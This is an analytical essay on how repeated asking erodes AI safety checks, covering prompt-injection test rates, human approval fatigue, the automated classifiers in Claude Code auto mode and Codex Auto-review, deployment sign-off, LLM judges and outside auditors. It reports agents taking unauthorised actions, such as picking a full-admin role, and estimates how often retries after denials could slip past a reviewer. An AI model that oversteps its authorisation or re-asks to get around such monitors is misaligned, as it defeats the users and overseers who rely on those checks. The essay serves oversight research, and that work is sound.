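Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Each configuration faced 72 scenarios ten times, for 720 attempts. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models running with auto mode, which automatically checks the agent's actions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on, and 19.03% succeeded with the agent in full-access mode.

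These rates are per try, and Anthropic's post doesn't give per-scenario rates. A rate of 5.83% means 42 successes, which could have come from as few as 5 scenarios (7% of the total) or as many as 42 (58%). If every scenario were equally vulnerable, about 45% would have at least one success in ten tries. The same per-try rate could therefore describe an agent that is very vulnerable in a few scenarios or one that is slightly vulnerable in almost all of them, and these problems need different fixes.

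Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both rates for other prompt-injection tests. The table shows three results for models using extended reasoning without added safeguards. The last column shows what the per-scenario rate would be, given the per-try rate, if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

| Test and model | Tries per scenario | Per-try rate | Scenarios with a success | If equally vulnerable |
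|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 98% |
| Browser, Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |

In all three cases, the successful attempts were concentrated in fewer scenarios than chance would produce. In the browser test, Claude Opus 5 failed 3.7% of the time on average, but it resisted every attempt in 118 scenarios and failed more than 40% of the time in the other 11.

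The table also shows why a per-scenario rate means little without the number of tries. Claude Opus 5 has a much lower per-try rate in the coding test than in the browser test, but a higher per-scenario rate, largely because the attacker had 200 tries instead of 10. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. When a filter was added to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the per-try rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but a company that could choose which rate to publish could make the filter look either helpful or harmful.

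When no attempt succeeds, both measured rates are zero, but the true rates may not be. By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success are compatible with a per-try rate of up to 0.4%. If the result depends mostly on the scenario, as the table suggests, the test is closer to 72 independent observations, and up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Neither limit covers new kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older Claude model, and Anthropic warns in its system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Willison (2026) wrote in September that a security researcher had found an attack that worked against auto mode.

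### Retesting a fix

After red-teamers find a flaw, the developer tries to fix it and tests again, this time hoping that no attack works. If the developer keeps adjusting the system and rerunning the same attacks until none works, this is re-asking until yes, and the clean final result hides the earlier runs in which an attack worked.

Chance alone can produce a clean run. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and the fix does nothing. In a test of 20 independent tries, all 20 will fail 36% of the time. If the developer makes up to five useless fixes and retests after each one, the chance of at least one clean run is 89%. The developer may also produce a fix that blocks only the exact attacks in the test. It would then pass every rerun, however many tries the test includes, but a slightly different attack would still work.

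A retest on attacks that the developer has never seen guards against the second problem. For auto mode, Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check against them. Apollo Research then tested the improved check on a separate set that it had kept back. In that set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which probably slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had worked on.

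The result is credible partly because Anthropic published it even though half of the missed attacks still got through, instead of trying again until none did. If the company now used the results from the second set to make further changes, that set would become another practice set, and the next retest would need new attacks.

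## Permission requests from AI agents

Auto mode handles permission requests that people used to answer. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run commands on the user's computer, some of which can delete files, publish private data or change a live system. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user most file edits, shell commands and network requests before carrying them out, and waits for a yes or no. Codex asks less often because it works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can read files and edit the project freely, and it needs approval only to act outside that area.

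In both cases, the user decides whether the agent may act. Most requests concern a new action, so this is not strictly re-asking until yes. But repeated requests make the user more likely to approve the next one, an effect security researchers call *approval fatigue*. The any-yes formula treats the false-acceptance rate as fixed, but the rate rises as repeated prompts tire the reviewer.

Fatigue carries over from one action to another partly because the prompts look alike. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2010 finding that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. A permission prompt has the same box and buttons every time. Only the command changes, and it may not reveal much. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script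 contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports had both problems).

Many users approve requests in advance. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. A rule that allows some commands approves every later request it covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against assuming that users who repeatedly click "allow" want to approve requests in advance, since the clicks may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

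### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

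The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch.

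Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session explains only some of the approvals, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Anthropic also doesn't state in its post whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would account for some of the decline.

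Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them, and they may have been less careful than developers are at work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

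Data from real use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they click without thinking. But most requests are harmless, and even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of those it sees. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do say no when they read what they are asked to approve. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, though, and not because it is dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so this is weaker evidence than the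 experiment.

People can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, and more than a third of the actions should have been blocked. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among routine ones. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

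Showing people fewer permission requests may make oversight safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study with no human reviewers, found that sending more requests to a tiring reviewer could make oversight less safe. The testers' figures illustrate this. Suppose a session contains one dangerous action. If the agent asks about everything and the action comes after 50 requests, the user stops it 5% of the time. A fresh user stops a dangerous action 17% of the time, so if a filter passes on only a few requests and has a 60% chance of including the dangerous one, the user stops it about 10% of the time (0.6 × 17%), which is still low but twice the rate without the filter.

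Yan found no such benefit in practice. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model handled the other eight actions, and it blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The sessions were probably too short for fatigue to matter much. A third group set rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach that reached them. (Yan recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.)

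### What the automated reviewers see

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an automated reviewer over which users had little or no control. This arrangement is becoming normal. Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and Anthropic now documents it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

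In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It lets most read-only actions and edits to project files through, and sends nearly everything else to a *classifier*, a second model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. It does not see the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. (This describes requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review.)

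Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, explains why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or command output. The agent can't use explanations to sway the classifier, which rules out the kind of pushback that changes other judges' verdicts. Hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the classifier because it doesn't see command output. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

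As Anthropic described it then, the classifier began with a fast filter instructed to lean towards blocking. If the filter blocked an action, the same model examined the same input again, this time reasoning first, and the second answer stood. An action could therefore run if either stage allowed it, which is an any-yes rule with a limit of two asks. The second stage cut wrong denials from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Harmless actions were about 14 times as likely as dangerous ones to be allowed by the filter alone, but only about 6 times as likely to be allowed by the whole system. This is a reasonable way to re-ask, because the number of asks is fixed and the published error rates already include both stages.

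OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate Codex agent, receives more context: the exact request, the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their output. It can also run read-only checks, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. The extra context can settle whether an action is safe, but it also means the main agent's account of events can influence the verdict. When Anthropic tried including such material, its classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

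Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

### Why a denial doesn't end the run

Both systems let the agent carry on after a denial. Claude Code's agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". In the original design, Anthropic also instructed the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Codex gets a similar instruction and must stop and ask the user unless it has a materially safer alternative.

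The case for letting an agent try again after a denial is that reviewers also deny harmless actions. At Anthropic's wrong-denial rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 harmless actions under review has a 55% chance of at least one wrong denial, if the errors are independent. If every denial ended the run, long unattended tasks would often fail for no good reason. Anthropic makes this argument and notes that under its design a wrong denial usually requires only one retry.

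Wrong denials may outnumber right ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. A reviewer with Anthropic's published error rates would deny about 8 of those 10, along with 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so five in six denials would be mistakes. Reconsidering a denial therefore corrects an error more often when nearly every request is harmless than at the code-review gate used earlier, where half the submissions were bad, most refusals were right, and reconsidering them did damage.

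The next request may also be for something safer. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. A request for a read-only role would be a new request and should be judged separately.

### When repeated denials stop the agent

Both companies limit how many denials an agent can collect:

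| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code goes back to prompting the user | Codex aborts the turn and shows a warning |

The figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, and users can't change them. Those for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation as of May. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one user message. In Codex, any verdict other than a denial resets the count of denials in a row, so only the overall limit catches denials scattered among approvals. In Claude Code, approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on.

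A reviewer can wrongly deny several requests in a row because its mistakes repeat. If the mistakes were independent, a 0.4% error rate would produce three in a row about once in 16 million tries. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, for example that a particular storage server belongs to the company. The user can supply that information, which is a good reason to involve a person after repeated blocks.

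In early 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run at the limit, since there was nobody to ask. Under the current rule, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few wrong denials from ending a long job, but it also means the limits no longer cap the number of requests an unattended agent can make.

### Overruling a denial on the record

A user who thinks Auto-review wrongly denied an action can approve it for a single retry, choosing from a list of up to ten recent denials that Codex keeps for each conversation. The approval covers only that exact action in the same context, not similar actions later. Auto-review then checks the retry. Its input includes the user's approval, but it can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

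This is a sound appeal because the earlier refusal stays on record and the new evidence is real. Codex itself records the user's approval, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim. In the insurance experiment described earlier, by contrast, the model accepted a receipt that didn't exist. Picking a denied action from a list also takes more thought than clicking through another prompt, although a tired user could still choose badly.

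Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature. A user can mark a denied action for retry, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try again. Users can also clear many blocks by stating what they want, but only if they describe the exact action. For example, a direct request to force-push a branch authorises overwriting its history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Some rules, including the built-in one against data exfiltration, apply whatever the user says.

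### What three tries could let through

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user hadn't authorised. If each request for such an action had an independent 17% chance of approval, three requests would produce at least one approval 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, which would make the chance of at least one approval in three requests about 26% to 65%.

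The miss rate also depends on the actions. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, which were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of a set of synthetic cases. These tests differ too much to rank the two products, but they show how fast the risk could grow with repeated requests. The table's last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between verdicts on the same action, instead of independence, and uses the beta distribution from earlier.

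| Test | Missed on one request | At least one yes in three, independent | At least one yes in three, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | 17% | 43% | 19% |
| Anthropic, tester study | 11% | 30% | 13% |
| OpenAI, synthetic cases | 9.7% | 26% | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 97% | 73% |

Repeated requests are probably not independent, because whatever makes the classifier miss a dangerous action tends to persist. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The message it misread is still there on the next request, so it may make the same mistake again. It will probably keep rejecting dangerous actions that don't depend on such a misreading.

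The nearest published measurement comes from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which showed auto mode thousands of actions that an agent's task didn't require, then repeated the test with identical input. Between 95.4% and 95.9% of the verdicts stayed the same. Auto mode had allowed a little over half of the unneeded actions, so independent verdicts would have matched only about half the time, and the observed agreement implies a correlation of roughly 0.9. In one repeat, auto mode allowed 80 actions that it had correctly denied the first time. The paper's other figures suggest that it had initially denied about 1,300 such actions, so it allowed around 6% of them when asked again.

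That only loosely supports the lower column of estimates. Many of the unneeded actions were harmless, such as checking an account balance, and auto mode isn't designed to block those. Each repeat was also an independent sample, whereas an agent that has just been denied usually changes its request, which may make the action safer or may only make approval more likely.

The correlation matters most for unattended runs, where the agent can keep asking. At a 17% miss rate, twenty independent requests would get at least one yes 98% of the time, but only 22% of the time with a correlation of 0.9. In an attended session, the user takes over after three denials in a row. If that user caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, the action would run 92% of the time under independence. The user would probably look more carefully at a prompt that appears after three blocks, though, because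 such prompts are unusual. Yan's second group, who saw only what a model had passed on to them, still approved 46% of the overreach.

Neither company has published the figure that would settle most of this, which is the share of denied dangerous actions that the reviewer approves within the next two requests in the same session. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the denials it receives, and that OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer. They don't report how many of the later approvals were mistakes. Counting those would require someone to check the approved actions independently, since the reviewer's own approvals may be wrong.

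## Deployment sign-off

Before a company releases a model, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. They usually rely on tests with a pass limit, such as how often the model may give dangerous help when asked. One approval covers everything the model does after release. The developer often sets the limit, runs the test and makes the decision itself.

Suppose the limit for some kind of dangerous request is a 1% failure rate. The developer sends the model 299 such requests and releases it only if it handles every one safely. A model right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing this test (0.99^299), and a model that fails 2% of the time passes about once in 420 tests.

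The test also often rejects safe models. A model that fails on 0.5% of requests, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. A developer whose safe model is rejected has an honest reason to want another test, but a larger test planned from the start would be better. With 3,000 requests and up to 20 failures allowed, the chance of passing an unsafe model stays under 5%, and the 0.5% model passes 92% of the time.

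Sign-off is seldom tidy in practice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Much of the decision is a judgment about many tests at once, which leaves more room for re-asking because there may be no fixed rule to break.

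### Where another ask can enter

After a failed test, the developer can train the model a little more and test the new version. It can also retest the same version, which may pass by chance because a model's answers vary from run to run and the new test uses a different sample of requests.

The developer can also change the test. If the model failed on three of the 299 requests, someone will look closely at those three and may decide that the requests were unrealistic or the grader was too strict. That may be right, but nobody looks as closely at the 296 that the model passed, where similar mistakes could have helped it. A fairer correction would apply the new grading instructions to all 299 answers.

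Changing the limit doesn't require a new test. If the limit were 2.6% instead of 1%, three failures in 299 would count as a pass at the same 5% error rate. The developer can also take the same evidence to a different evaluator.

Limits do change between decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists thresholds updated since the previous report for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, such as finding that the old one measured the wrong thing. Readers can judge the change most easily if the company applies both the old and the new threshold to the same results.

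### Six versions at the limit

If six versions of a model each fail on exactly 1% of requests, each has about a 95% chance of failing its own 299-request test. If the test results are independent, the probability that all six fail is 0.95^6, or 73.5%, so the probability that at least one passes is 26.5%.

The version that passes is no safer than the other five. Given a million such requests, each of the six would give dangerous help about 10,000 times. If the developer reports only the passing test, it can truthfully say that the test has a 5% error rate, but the procedure that chose the model has an error rate of 26.5%. If the developer can test any number of versions, one will eventually pass, after 20 tests on average.

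Versions of one model are similar, so their results are probably correlated, especially if the developer reuses the same requests. Correlation alone would put the figure between 5% and 26.5%. But if the developer also trains on the failures, a version may learn to handle only those 299 requests, and its chance of passing could be close to 100%.

If the developer knows in advance that it will test six versions, it can divide the 5% error rate equally among them. Each version must then pass a test with an error rate of 0.83%, which takes 477 requests without a failure. It takes fewer requests to pick one version using practice requests and then test only that version on 299 new ones.

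### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the developer knows whether each answer is safe. In practice, an LLM judge usually decides, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers, and the judge makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for these mistakes.

The method needs two sets of answers. People label a small calibration set, and the judge labels the same answers, which gives an estimate of its error rates. The judge alone then labels a much larger set. In the terms used for gates, the judge flags a share 1 − f of bad answers and, wrongly, a share 1 − t of good ones. If the limit on the failure rate is α, a model exactly at the limit should have this share of its answers flagged:

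r = (1 − t)(1 − α) + (1 − f)α

For a limit of 10% and the gate used earlier (f = 5%, t = 90%), r is 18.5%, so comparing the share of answers the judge flags with 10% would be far too strict. With a lenient judge, the same comparison is dangerous. A judge like many of those that Jain and colleagues tested (f = 75%, t = 96%) would flag only 8.2% of the answers from a model that failed 20% of the time, so the model would appear to meet the 10% limit while failing twice as often as allowed.

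The model has to come in somewhat below r, because both sets are samples and chance could have favoured it. For a 5% error rate, the cut-off is

r − 1.645 × √[ r(1 − r)/n + α²f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − α)²t(1 − t)/m₀ ]

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. The first term under the root accounts for sampling error in the large set. The other two account for errors in the estimates of f and t, so fewer human labels make the test stricter.

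The table applies the formula to a 10% limit, with 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 1,000, of which 60 are bad. The third column shows each cut-off converted to the model's own failure rate.

| Evidence used | Judge must flag less than | Failure rate this corresponds to | Chance that a model failing 6% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 human labels alone | – | 8.4% | over 99% |
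| Judge with f = 5%, t = 98% | 10.3% | 9.0% | over 99% |
| Judge with f = 5%, t = 90% | 16.9% | 8.1% | 96% |
| Judge with f = 75%, t = 96% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 26% |

The judge with t = 90% is slightly worse than no judge, despite its 10,000 extra verdicts. It wrongly flags so many good answers that a small error in estimating t outweighs the information it adds. Labeling 100,000 answers with this judge would raise the 8.1% only to 8.2%, whereas ten times as many human labels would raise it to 9.1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues give an exact condition for when a judge is worth using, which a team can check before paying for the large set.

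The lenient judge is no longer dangerous once the developer has measured its leniency, but it fails a good model about three times in four. This will tempt the developer to try again, but finding a stricter judge would be better.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper's main theorem shows that a model at or above the limit passes with probability no higher than the chosen error rate, here 5%, plus a term that shrinks as both sets grow, so the guarantee is approximate. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, the false-pass rate stayed at about the intended 5%, though the models were small. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's verdicts without modelling its errors and usually detected good models more often.

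The approximation is weakest when the calibration set is very small or when failures are rare, as the ones that matter most at sign-off are. With a limit of 1%, the cut-off for the judge with t = 90% would be 9.2%. That judge would flag 10% of the answers from a model that never failed, so the model would usually be refused release. Certifying very low failure rates requires either a judge with almost no false alarms or a great many human labels.

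The 5% applies to one test of one model with a judge chosen beforehand. If the developer tests six versions, the chance that at least one falsely passes rises much as it did above. Reusing the calibration set doesn't solve this, because if the human labels happen to make the judge look better at catching bad answers than it is, the cut-off will be too generous for every version. Error rates measured on one version may also be wrong for the next. In Iyengar's study, the coding tests missed far more of a strong model's faulty programs than of a weak one's.

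Choosing the judge is another way to ask again. A team could try ten judges or grading prompts on the calibration set and keep whichever gives the model the best chance of passing, without ever rerunning the final test. Trying several judges is fine if the team follows the advice of Feng, Shen and colleagues, which is to pick the judge on separate labelled data or correct for the number tried. In one of their comparisons, combining prompts produced fewer errors of both kinds than using either prompt alone.

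### A second test on withheld attacks

Apollo Research's retest of auto mode on withheld attacks, described earlier, is a good example of a legitimate repeat query. Apollo had planted these synthetic attacks in real records of coding agents at work, and they covered broad failures, data theft and threats to safety. Before the retest, Anthropic had changed auto mode itself, mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work.

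By a rough estimate, the change seems to have helped nearly as much with the withheld attacks, which Anthropic had not seen, as with the ones it had studied. The old version missed 12% of attacks across both sets. If it missed the same share of the withheld attacks, the new version missed about 7.8% of them (half of the old misses, plus 2% of the other 88%), close to its reported rate of 7% across both sets.

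The post leaves out how many versions of the classifier Anthropic tried before the retest, whether Apollo ran the retest more than once, and how many attacks each set contained. These omissions are ordinary for a product announcement and aren't evidence that anyone retested until the result looked good, but they mean readers have to trust that nobody did.

### What developers disclose

Developers report most of their safety tests in *system cards*, documents published alongside a model, and set out their limits in safety frameworks. The best cards describe repeated testing. Anthropic's February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists six snapshots that the company tested for catastrophic risks: an early one, two trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, two release candidates and the final model.

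Testing six snapshots can make sign-off stricter or looser, depending on how many must pass. If each snapshot fails exactly 1% of the time and the results are independent, requiring all six to pass the 299-request test gives about a one in 64 million chance of a wrong yes. Requiring only one to pass raises that chance to the 26.5% calculated above. A card that lists its snapshots should therefore also give the rule for combining their results.

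A verdict can also be based on a slightly different model from the one people end up using. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI warned that the production model's scores might vary slightly because of later updates, final parameters and the system prompt. Even with this warning, a reader can't tell whether a model that only just passed would have passed in its final form.

Safety frameworks can state in advance when their limits may change. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge doing so. The public acknowledgment matters because it keeps the new requirement from being mistaken for the original one.

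As of early 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses repeated tests to catch dangerous models rather than to approve them. It sets alert thresholds meant to show that a model could reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. If the developer acts on every alert, more tests make the system safer. A test that catches a dangerous model 70% of the time would catch it at least once in two independent rounds 91% of the time. This benefit disappears if the developer can clear an alert by running the test again.

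To rule out re-asking, a reader needs four things from a card: every version tested, the number of runs of each test, any results the developer set aside and why, and any change to a test or limit after the first result. If a card omits any of these, the process may still have been sound, but the reader can't tell whether the approval came from a single planned attempt, the best of an unknown number of attempts, or something in between.

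### When the applicant decides when to stop

Whoever controls the tests keeps some advantage even when they disclose every result. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who pays for research and shares the results to persuade an evaluator to approve something, such as a new drug. Both sides see the same evidence, but the applicant wants approval, while the evaluator wants it only if the product is good enough.

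A simplified version with free testing shows why it matters when the developer stops. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe before any tests, and the evaluator will approve it once that chance reaches 80%. Each test result raises or lowers the chance. The developer keeps testing until it either reaches 80% or falls close to zero.

An evaluator who has calculated a probability correctly can't expect new evidence to move it in a known direction, because they would already have allowed for that. The possible final probabilities must therefore average to the starting 50%. If x is the chance of reaching 80%, and the probability otherwise falls to zero, then 0.8x = 0.5, and x is 62.5%. The developer wins approval for every safe model and a quarter of the unsafe ones. Nobody has hidden a result or miscalculated anything, and 80% of the approved models are safe, as the evaluator believes.

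If approving and refusing seem equally good at an 80% probability that the model is safe, the evaluator gains nothing from stopping there and would prefer to see more tests. If it could commit to approving only at 95%, a developer with free tests would continue to 95%, and only about 5% of unsafe models would get through. Without that commitment, its threat to refuse below 95% is weak, because the developer knows that the evaluator would rather approve than refuse once the probability is a little over 80%.

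But a developer that has to pay for each test may give up on a good model if the standard is too high. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, giving the applicant authority is best for society as a whole. That could apply to a small developer with a low-risk product, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model, where an unsafe release could do much more harm than the tests cost.

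A developer that signs off on its own model is both applicant and evaluator. It can resolve to wait for 95%, but nobody else can hold it to that.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can supply the missing second party, provided the developer can't choose among reviews. Suppose reviewers endorse 90% of sound safety cases and 20% of unsound ones. A single reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to endorse a sound case as an unsound one. If the developer commissions three independent reviews and publishes only a favorable one, a sound case is only about twice as likely as an unsound one to get a published endorsement. A developer that already knows which reviewer is lenient can get the same advantage from a single review.

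Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how much the terms of a review can vary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions.

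The publication of a critical review under those terms counts in Anthropic's favour. But even if the company never uses its veto, outsiders see only the reviews it let through and can't tell whether it blocked others.

The terms then changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still redact them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss,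 so readers know that evidence is missing even though they can't check it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was also mixed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A summary that left out the second point would make the review sound like an unqualified approval.

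METR also handles revised documents well. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and an appendix on the differences. It did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) concluded that the section didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took Anthropic's planned changes into account and reached the same conclusion. METR still recommends that readers use the original, so the second answer Anthropic received didn't replace the first.

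Companies have less room to choose when one reviewer examines several of them at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The exercise was a pilot, though, and a company expecting a bad review could presumably have stayed out.

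### Who picks the auditor

Outside audits are about to become more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

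How far these audits can prevent re-asking depends on who chooses the auditor and what happens to a bad report. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Those are sensible conditions, but an auditor can meet them and still want the company to invite it back. If a developer can replace its auditor after a bad annual audit, it can still re-ask until an auditor says yes, only more slowly.

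There is good evidence from another industry that this matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the random assignment alone achieved.

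Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI, because few organisations have the necessary skills and developers worry about leaks. Disclosure is easier. In the US, Regulation S-K requires a listed company that changes its financial auditor to disclose recent disagreements with the old one and ask it for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI developers would have to cover reviews that the developer ended early or never published, since refusals to sign off are most likely to go unreported in those cases.

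## Sequential testing: when it is safe to keep asking

A developer who keeps testing until the results look good enough is using *optional stopping*, which means deciding whether to continue based on the results so far. Re-asking until yes is its crudest form. Optional stopping invalidates an ordinary significance test even when everyone can see every result, but a gate can use other statistical tests that allow it.

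### Why repeated checks break an ordinary test

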